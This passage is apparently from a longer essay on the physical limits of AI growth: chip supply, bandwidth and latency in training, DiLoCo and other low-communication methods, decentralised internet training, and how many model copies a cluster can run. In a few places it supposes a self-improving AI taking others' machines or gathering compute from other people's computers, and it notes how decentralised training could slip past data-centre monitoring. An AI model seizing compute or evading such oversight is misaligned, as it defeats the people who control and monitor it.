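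For the next few years, chip production and new power connections limit how much compute anyone can have. Cooling adds cost and takes up land. The efficiency limit of silicon may start to matter in the late 2030s, or earlier if Frank is right, and Landauer's bound is further off. An AI faces the same delays as the company that runs it. At the present rate, the largest site takes almost four years to increase its compute a hundredfold, so a system that improved its own software in weeks would have to run on the machines already built, including any it could take from somebody else.

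## How bandwidth and delay limit one training run or one mind

A million chips speed up a model's training only if they can all work on it at once. Each chip then needs results from the others, and it sits idle if those results arrive late. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message arrives. A developer can usually get more bandwidth by buying more cables and switches. Latency is harder to reduce, partly because no signal travels faster than light.

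### How chips share a training step

A language model processes text in layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplying a large matrix of parameters by a large matrix of activations, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at that point. Each training step runs a batch of text, usually a few million tokens, forward through the layers. The program then works backward through them to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters before the next step begins.

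Some of the computation in a training run has to happen in order. A layer needs the output of the layer before it, and a training step needs the parameters that the previous step produced. The rest can run in parallel, and *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide it.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | How often |
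|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for all the parameters | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results for every token | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations for every token | At each boundary between groups of layers |
| Expert parallelism | Alternative versions of a layer | Activations for the tokens sent elsewhere | In every layer that has experts |

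Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models has several sets of parameters, called experts, and a routing program that uses little compute sends each token to one or a few of them.

The four methods send very different amounts of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with two matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers, for a total of 121 billion parameters. A developer trains it on 4,096 chips in batches of 4 million tokens. The developer runs 64 copies of the model, divides the layers of each copy into 8 groups, and splits every matrix across 8 chips. (Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, used the same division.) In each step, a chip receives about 34 billion numbers for tensor parallelism, 3.7 billion for data parallelism and 0.17 billion for pipeline parallelism.

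If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the arithmetic for one step takes 1.8 seconds. The tensor traffic alone would take 1.3 seconds over the ordinary network between H100 machines. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one machine, where the links between chips are much faster.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can waste a lot of time. If the whole batch moves through 8 groups of layers together, only one group is working at any moment and the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time. The solution is to cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces that follow one another, like cars on an assembly line. With P groups of layers, the idle share is then

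(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m),

which comes to 18 per cent for 8 groups and 32 pieces. A cleverer schedule fills the gaps with work that no other chip is waiting for, and can remove the idle time completely. But it still needs about twice as many pieces as there are groups, and small pieces cause trouble of their own, as explained below.

### The cost of adding numbers together

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an operation called all-reduce. Each of N chips starts with its own value, such as one parameter's gradient computed from its share of the batch, and all-reduce gives every chip the sum.

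Assume that each message carries one number, the sum of everything its sender has collected so far. A chip can't know the total until information from all the other chips has reached it, directly or through others, which takes at least N − 1 messages. At that point only one chip has the total. The other N − 1 chips each need at least one more message, so the minimum is 2(N − 1) messages. Shared equally, each chip receives

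2(N − 1)/N

numbers for every number summed.

A simple method achieves this minimum. Four chips are connected in a ring, and each divides its list of numbers into quarters. At each move, every chip sends one quarter to the next chip, which adds its own values for that quarter. After three moves, each chip has the finished total for one quarter. Three more moves copy the finished quarters to every chip. Each chip has then received six quarters, or 1.5 times the length of its list, which matches the formula.

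With a thousand chips the figure is 1.998, and it never reaches 2. So the amount of data each chip receives hardly grows with the size of the group, but the delay can. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the time for an all-reduce as

T = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2(N − 1)α,

where M is the amount of data to sum, B is the bandwidth of a link and α is the latency of one message. Summing 10 gigabytes over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second takes 0.4 seconds, plus the delays. If α is a microsecond, the delays add 2 milliseconds for a thousand chips and 2 seconds for a million. Engineers can avoid most of that by arranging the chips in a tree, so that the delay grows only with the logarithm of their number. Some networks also do the addition in their switches, which roughly halves the data each chip has to receive.

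Each kind of parallelism adds more overhead as a developer uses more of it. The number of chips is the product of the amounts of each kind, so a developer can use more chips with less overhead by increasing all the kinds together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, in a simplified case, the best plan for a cluster 16 times as large uses twice as many copies of the model, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many chips sharing each matrix.

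### Why larger runs use their chips less well

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter implies that a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. If the batch size stays the same, each step involves ten times more arithmetic and the run needs ten times more steps. To finish in the same time, the developer needs a hundred times more chips, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

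Small pieces of work are inefficient because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but requires moving only 3d² numbers, so memory traffic matters more as d shrinks. With 8-bit numbers, d has to be at least about 900 to keep an H100 fully busy. At 450, the chip spends half its time waiting for memory. Traffic between chips also matters more as the pieces of work get smaller.

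A larger batch would give each chip more to do, but only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, rather like the result of an opinion poll. A poll of 2,000 people is better than a poll of 200, but a poll of 20 million tells nobody much more than a poll of 2 million. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the progress from one step is

G = G_max / (1 + b_c/b),

where b is the batch size, G_max is the progress from an unlimited batch and b_c is the critical batch size. A batch of size b_c makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91 per cent of it, so the developer pays for ten times more calculation and gets 1.8 times the progress.

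The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because a better model's remaining mistakes take more examples to detect. If it is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, it grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute can use a batch only about twice as big. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made this their baseline assumption. They also assumed that larger models have more layers, as the Chinchilla team's models did, although that team never tested whether its choice of depth was best.

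They then wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month training run among a given number of chips. For ordinary models on H100s, utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 calculates much faster than the A100, but its memory and network didn't improve by as much, so a newer chip can lower the limit even while making each calculation cheaper.

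| Hardware (H100 chips) | FLOP at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fastest links and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ |

The paper rounds the first threshold to 10²⁸ and estimates that specialised links on sale in 2024 could raise it to about 10³⁰. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because they depend on the square or even the fourth power of quantities that nobody knows exactly. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the program assumes that chips never fail and that experts always receive equal shares of the tokens.

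### The latency wall

A rich developer can afford low utilisation. Ten times as many chips still do about five times as much work when bandwidth is the bottleneck, but no extra work gets done if the bottleneck is latency.

Adding chips can't shorten a training step below a certain minimum. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same research, calculates this minimum for a model with 120 layers. Each layer needs four matrix multiplications that must run one after another, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step needs 480 in sequence. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and the network adds about as much again, so each one takes at least 9 microseconds and the whole step at least 4.3 milliseconds.

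About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for roughly 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size on that much data takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a limit the paper's abstract rounds to 10³¹.

In symbols, the largest possible run is proportional to

(b × t / (L × t_L))²,

where b is the batch size, t is the length of the run, L is the number of layers and t_L is the smallest delay per multiplication. Cutting t_L by a factor of ten raises the limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that anything like present technology could achieve, since the delay between chips would then be only a few times the delay of reading a chip's own memory. Latency has also improved more slowly than any other relevant feature of GPUs since 2017.

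Larger batches are the more promising route. Shortly before the paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues reported that the critical batch size grows with nearly the square root of the amount of training text. By their formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use batches of about 100 million tokens. Epoch AI calculated that, with this scaling, utilisation would not start to fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek's estimate, in which batch size grows faster, would raise that threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but many of the models behind it had trained on more text than the 20-token rule recommends. Research on batch size could therefore matter more than all the hardware improvements in the table. Epoch AI suspected that the leading laboratories already had unpublished measurements of their own.

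Wider models with fewer layers would help too, if they learn as well as deeper ones. A developer could also train a larger model on less text than the rule recommends, which takes fewer steps but gets less capability out of the same compute.

For now, money and electricity are tighter limits than latency. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Even a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about six million H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the chips alone would draw 4.4 gigawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so a single site may be able to power the smaller run around the end of the decade.

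Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the threshold in around three years, or late 2027. But starting from the largest known run it cites, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing at its stated rate of four to five times a year, they would take closer to four years. The date may slip further because developers have since found ways to improve models without much growth in training compute.

Hardware has moved toward the third row of the table. The 2024 calculation assumed that 8 chips per machine share the fastest links, and NVIDIA's racks now connect 72. This should raise the threshold, but the chips in those racks also calculate much faster, which lowers it. Reddi's 2026 formula has the same two terms for bandwidth and delay, so newer hardware changes the numbers without removing either limit.

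A bigger change is that developers now spend much more of their compute on reinforcement learning. A model can make thousands of attempts at a problem on separate groups of chips, which need to exchange little data until the next parameter update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits are for pretraining, so they don't carry over directly. But each attempt still takes as long as its chain of reasoning, and adding chips doesn't shorten that time much.

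For an AI that improves itself quickly, *t* may be the most important term in the formula, because both thresholds are proportional to the square of the time available. If a laboratory wanted to train each new model from scratch in one week instead of thirteen, utilisation would start to fall at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the latency wall would be at 1.2 × 10²⁹. An AI controlling the same chips could avoid some of these limits by making small changes to an existing model or learning to train with larger batches, but it couldn't shorten the development cycle indefinitely just by adding hardware.

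### Databases are easier to spread out

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, the old discussion of Benthall's post, includes a disagreement about whether computer systems can grow without such losses. One commenter argued that every distributed system suffers from diminishing returns because its overhead grows faster than the number of processors. Another answered that good designs have a total overhead proportional to n log n, where n is the number of machines. The overhead per machine is then proportional to log n, so it only triples when a system grows from a thousand machines to a billion.

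His main example was a database divided among many machines, called shards. A directory machine records which shard holds which data. If each entry takes 500 bytes, a directory with 5 terabytes of storage can track 10 billion shards. Adding a second level of directories to track the first raises the limit to 10²⁰ shards. Five levels are enough for 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and a lookup takes only five steps. The internet's address system works in a similar way, and search engines also divide their work among huge numbers of machines.

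His opponent pointed out that real machines take up space, so the speed of light becomes a limit long before anyone runs out of atoms. Trading firms, for example, put their computers next to the stock exchange to save time. The reply was that trading is unusual, and that if a system can tolerate messages that cross the planet, adding machines in between doesn't slow those messages. The commenter estimated that a planet-sized system would have a total delay of about 1.5 seconds.

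The commenter's argument is right for databases and search, where each machine can handle its own part of the data without knowing what the others have found. He applied it to processing *more* data with more machines and excluded processing the same data faster. A laboratory that adds chips to finish a training run by a fixed date is trying to process the same data faster, so the argument does not cover it.

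The difference is large even for a modest model. Training 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.5 million steps, if each batch has 4 million tokens. Suppose half the chips are on the far side of the Earth, and a signal takes 100 milliseconds to get there. If the two halves exchange gradients once per step and wait 200 milliseconds for the round trip, they lose about six days over the whole run. If they share every matrix in a 100-layer model, they have to wait for 400 messages in every step, and the delays add up to more than three years. (The first arrangement would still need enormous bandwidth, which is why engineers have developed training methods that communicate rarely.)

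Running a finished model is more like search. A million copies answering a million unrelated questions need to exchange almost no data, so the n log n argument applies to them quite well. An AI could therefore grow very large as a collection of separate copies long after the training of any single model had reached its limit.

### How fast one train of thought can go

A single copy working on one hard question also has a serial bottleneck, because it writes its reasoning one token at a time. Each token depends on the earlier ones and has to pass through all the layers in order. If there are 100 layers, with two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. That limits the copy to about 550 tokens a second, which is still more than a hundred times the pace of speech.

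The figure is specific to hardware like that in the latency calculation. Specialised chips can reduce the delay, and so can using a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks all together. But a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would need some such improvement, and buying more ordinary chips wouldn't provide it.

The same problem appears when a mind gets physically larger. Sandberg measures it with the ratio

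S = length / (speed × time),

where length is the size of the system, speed is how fast its signals travel and time is how long one basic operation takes. S is roughly the number of operations that a part can perform while it waits for a signal from the other side. For a human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres per second and a millisecond per operation, S is about 1. Speeding up the operations without making the system smaller raises S, and all the distances inside it become longer in terms of its own time.

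Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away. A person hardly notices this delay, but a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as 100 seconds and would wait more than three subjective minutes for the answer to a question.

Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. Light travels that far through empty space in a tenth of a second, and a human mind takes a few tenths of a second to act as a whole. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 30 kilometres for a mind a thousand times faster and 30 metres for one a million times faster. But heat is harder to remove from a smaller mind, so a very fast mind has to be either small and extremely hot, or much more efficient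 than today's computers.

Connections also take up room. If every part of a system had a direct link to every other part, doubling the system's radius would give it 8 times as many parts and 64 times as many links. Sandberg sketched a solid computer with a radius of 9,000 kilometres in which each part has only about a hundred links, and one link in a hundred is long. Even in this design, the cables take up about 2,200 times as much space as the parts they connect. The processors form a shell 1.35 kilometres thick, and cables fill nearly all the rest. In a mind of that size, most pairs of parts would have no direct link.

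### When one mind becomes several

No sharp size separates one mind from a collection of minds, and Sandberg gives a good reason to doubt that delay alone splits a mind. In the human brain, fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower systems act when needed. People still experience themselves as a single mind, and often believe they consciously decided to do something that a lower level had started several hundred milliseconds earlier. This sense of unity can even survive the loss of the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could have more levels, with the highest ones spread over great distances and working slowly.

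A system can behave as one mind if its parts can consult one another before they have to act, and this is a more useful test than size. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person, a decision that takes a subjective hour lasts 3.6 seconds on the clock. That is long enough for 18 round trips between opposite sides of the Earth, so a system the size of the planet can make that decision as one mind. A decision that takes a subjective second lasts only a millisecond. In that time a signal can travel through at most about 100 kilometres of fibre and back, so parts that are further apart have to decide separately.

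The same system could therefore act as one mind when it plans a factory and as thousands of minds when it fights off a computer attack. Large institutions divide decisions in a similar way, with headquarters setting the budget and branch offices handling local problems as they arise. The delay doesn't cancel the AI's speed advantage, because a message to a human office on the far side of the world also takes 100 milliseconds, and the staff may then take a day to answer it. But the AI's distant parts could learn different things and commit to conflicting actions before they heard from each other, even if they had started as identical copies.

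## Training one model across distant data centres

Engineers have learned to train a language model on groups of computers that are too far apart to communicate constantly. Each group works alone for a while, and the groups combine their results later. If the method works well enough, a developer that can't get enough power at one site can use several.

Suppose two data centres each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, and a training step takes 10 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a link of 100 gigabits per second carries in 160 seconds. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, they wait 160 seconds for every 10 seconds of work. Exchanging results once every 100 steps spreads that wait over 1,000 seconds of work, so the chips are busy 86 per cent of the time. With this schedule, the sites lose no time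 if they can keep training during the transfer.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which many separate devices train a shared model on their own data. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every site, or worker, starts from the same shared parameters θ and has its own portion of the training text.
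2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Worker i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. The workers calculate how far each of them has moved and average the differences. With k workers, this gives Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ), the "outer gradient".
4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every worker receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

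For example, one parameter might start at a shared value of 1.00. Two workers train separately and finish at 0.90 and 0.94. Their values fell by 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ, the average fall, is 0.08. Subtracting Δ from the old value gives 0.92, the average of the two workers' values.

Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly. Their outer optimiser has momentum, meaning it keeps a running total of earlier movements and continues partly in the same direction. In a simple version, if the running total was 0.05, the optimiser might multiply it by 0.9 and add the new movement of 0.08, giving 0.125. If it then moves by 80 per cent of that, the new shared value is 0.90.

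In the main test, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same compute and 500 times as much communication. Giving each worker text on different subjects, instead of a random mixture, made almost no difference to the final result.

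With this method, adding workers helps only up to a point. Using 64 workers instead of eight, and therefore eight times the compute, lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A model trained with eight times as many sequential updates did better, at 14.72, but took eight times as long to train.

### Sending the results in pieces

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer, but each one is still as large as before, and the workers stop while it happens. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, changed how the workers exchange their results:

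- The workers send a few layers at a time, on a staggered schedule. In a model with 24 layers, sending three at a time cuts the peak traffic eightfold.
- They keep training while the data is in transit. When the updated layers arrive, each worker blends them with its own newer version. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent.
- They send each difference in 4 bits, enough for its sign and a rough size, but add the differences together at full precision.

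With 4-bit numbers, the exchange in the trillion-parameter example takes 40 seconds instead of 160. If the model has 108 layers and the sites send three layers at a time, each group of three takes about a second, which fits easily inside a 10-second step.

In a test of the whole method, two workers trained a model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, yet both models finished with a loss of 2.45. Over a link of one gigabit per second, ordinary training would take an estimated 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75 hours. With a perfect network, both would take 6.75 hours.

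### Training through failures

Streaming DiLoCo still needs the workers to stay synchronised. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual all-reduce, which averages results across all workers, runs at the pace of the slowest link, and that one broken link can abort it. Their method does some of the averaging in the background and has workers swap results in random pairs. Each round of swaps roughly halves the disagreement between workers, measured by squared distance. If a swap fails, the workers' models are a little less alike, but training continues. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, this method kept the chips busier than DiLoCo did, and training progressed at a comparable rate.

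In April 2026 a Google team went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared parameters. At every step it collects one of 24 pieces of the model from the learners that are ready, uses their average to update that piece and sends it back. The learners never wait for the syncer or for each other. If a learner breaks down, the syncer leaves it out of the average. After a long failure, the learner copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

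This matters most in very large runs. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In ordinary training, each failure stops all the chips. An "elastic" system drops the affected chips and continues with the rest, but the rest must first pause for tens of seconds while the system reorganises. With separate learners, only the learner with the failed chip pauses.

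The team simulated these failures and calculated goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps.

| System | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 learners did a little over twice as much useful work as the elastic system. The real training runs used on the order of a thousand chips, and the team shrank the batches to imitate the loss of simulated chips. The team also called its assumed failure rate "aggressive", and the advantage would be smaller with more reliable chips.

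The models performed about equally well. After training on a trillion tokens with 1.2 million simulated chips, a 5-billion-parameter model from eight learners averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the elastic system's model. The team didn't report a quality test for the case with 86 per cent goodput, which used 16 learners on 2.4 million chips. The team's largest model had 9 billion parameters.

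In another experiment, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of chip that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 per cent. When it proceeded once any one learner was ready, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the learners got out of step and the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period for slower learners brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 per cent.

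Separate learners also make it easier to borrow idle chips. The team started with four learners and raised the number to 16 for half of the computation. This cut the training time by 38 per cent, while ordinary training with the same extra chips cut it by 20 per cent. With only a quarter more chips, ordinary training became slower, because reorganising the run took more time than the extra chips saved.

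### The cost in quality

An outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so theory gives little assurance that DiLoCo will work at larger scales. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size. They tuned the settings for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps, and used the trends to choose settings for two larger models. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

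| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Above that size, the penalty with four workers rises slightly, though a difference this small may be noise. Even a 1.1 per cent penalty takes about a quarter more compute to offset, according to the team's fitted curve for ordinary training.

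DiLoCo's tolerance for larger batches is a compensating advantage. According to the fitted trends, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times larger with two DiLoCo workers than in ordinary training. Training then takes about a third as many sequential steps, which would help a very large run avoid the latency wall.

One experiment had a much worse result. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot with 550 million parameters on eight GPUs, each acting as a separate worker. After pretraining, it scored 0.179 on a collection of benchmarks, against 0.207 for a normally trained copy. The gap widened when they trained both models on dialogue and instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the normal model then scored 33 per cent and the DiLoCo model 25 per cent, which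 is what guessing would achieve. Switching the DiLoCo model to ordinary training after pretraining didn't help.

Acker and colleagues suspect that long periods of separate work made the workers' internal representations incompatible, so that averaging them did lasting damage. However, their DiLoCo model's loss after pretraining was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the normal model's, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size with the same number of workers. The two groups trained on different text and exchanged results at different intervals, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap three or four times larger suggests that something in the chatbot's training was badly tuned. After Google's team fine-tuned its 5-billion-parameter models, those trained with Decoupled DiLoCo were as good as the normally trained one, or better. The damage therefore seems avoidable,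 though nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale.

### Linking large sites

DiLoCo allows large models to be trained over fairly modest links between data centres. Charles and colleagues simulated training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on chips spread over several sites. With ordinary training, the sites would need about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, they would need 4.3 gigabits per second.

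A rich developer can also buy the bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, though its summary gives the number as a dozen. Each site is next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre link the sites in a ring. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

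The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million steps, and each step can take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. A signal crosses the network in about 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is the main difficulty, because each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. At that rate, each exchange takes 220 milliseconds, and the exchanges together lengthen the run by at most 5 per cent.

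Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the computing racks another $150 billion, so the network adds well under 1 per cent to the total.

The batch size is the most doubtful assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs. If training worked well only with batches of 100 million tokens, each step would have to take about 0.44 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would make it 50% longer. The developer would then need more bandwidth, or a method like DiLoCo that exchanges results less often.

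The efforts companies had made public by late 2025 were more modest. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings close together. NVIDIA had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft planned a network to join large AI sites in different regions, including Fairwater in Wisconsin, for single training runs.

Epoch AI expected companies to prefer a single campus wherever they could get one. A training run over many sites has more links that can fail and needs permits in more places, and a future training method might need more communication than the network can carry. But Epoch expected companies to link several sites for projects above 10 gigawatts. If Epoch is right, the power available at one site limits a wealthy developer much less than the total supply of chips and electricity does.

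### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have no private fibre. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years.

Several groups have used methods like DiLoCo to train smaller models across distant data centres. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Its machines repeatedly worked alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged results for 7 minutes, so they spent 84 per cent of the time computing. Another company, Nous Research, trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. These runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousand times less than the largest models of 2025.

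In March 2026 *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join or leave without permission. A validation system checked their contributions. Its developers describe the model as "broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of similar size. Training a model this large on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 800 times less than was used to train Grok 4.

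The Covenant run used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. In a typical setting, each worker sends 32 of every 4,096 values and saves the rest to add to later rounds. This works if every worker can hold the whole model. Home computers usually can't, so a group of them has to split the layers among themselves and pass activations over the internet at every step.

Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, measured how compressing those activations affects a model with 512 million parameters. Compressing them by 87.5 per cent raised the loss from 2.73 to 2.84, and by 99 per cent raised it to 2.96. If the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted applies here, which is uncertain because the training text was different, even the smaller increase is equivalent to losing more than half the compute. Better settings,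 and leaving half of the workers uncompressed, brought the loss down to 2.80. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, compression kept the chips busy more than 97 per cent of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

Quality also falls as the number of workers grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same quality. That is a long extrapolation from experiments with eight workers, but even if it needed six times the compute, the method could still be useful to people with access to many idle machines.

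Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth probably won't stop training over the internet from growing, and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest active network it found ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The compute used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

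To judge how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at the largest networks built for other purposes. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, could have completed a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and keep growing rapidly for three to six years. It didn't expect them to catch up with frontier training runs this decade.

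Those figures are slightly inconsistent, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold expansion takes less than three years. By then, a frontier that grew fivefold a year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still about 16 times the compute of a training run on a Bitcoin-sized network. So Epoch AI's conclusion holds, but internet training would run out of machines sooner than its article implies. An AI that had to gather its compute from other people's computers would face the same shortage, as well as the loss of efficiency. Internet training is more likely to give small developers models that trail the frontier, which matters to governments that plan to monitor AI by watching large data centres.

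### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the machines run the current model on practice problems and send back its attempts for a program to score, rather than calculating gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up a few tens of kilobytes as text, while one set of gradients for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, about a million times more.

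The machines that write the attempts need regular copies of the updated model, each as large as a set of gradients. But they can keep working while a copy arrives, because training still succeeds on attempts from a version two to five steps old. If one machine is slow or disconnects, the others continue and the trainer receives fewer attempts.

Generating attempts also takes more machine time than learning from them, because the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token, while the gradient calculation can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. Some attempts are useless for training. A common method raises the probability of attempts that score better than others on the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all the attempts at a problem get the same score.

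Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines across the internet to train INTELLECT-2 in this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. It discarded groups of attempts with equal scores, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The company trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster, so the approach hasn't yet been shown to work over the internet at that size. At the same ratio, though, a developer would need fast connections for only a fifth of its compute and could put the rest wherever it found power.

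## Coordinating copies of an AI and coordinating people

A developer that has trained a model can run many copies of it at once and have them work together. Firms and states also get many people to work together, and researchers have studied groups of people for much longer than groups of AI copies. Copies are far cheaper to add and train than employees, but it's less clear that they work together any better, because experiments so far have had mixed results.

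### How many copies a cluster can run

At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a model with 100 billion of them needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a copy that writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. A cluster that delivers 10²⁰ FLOP per second can run at most

10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹³) = 5 million copies.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the cluster has 250,000 chips and runs 20 copies on each. Each copy writes about 30 times faster than a person talks.

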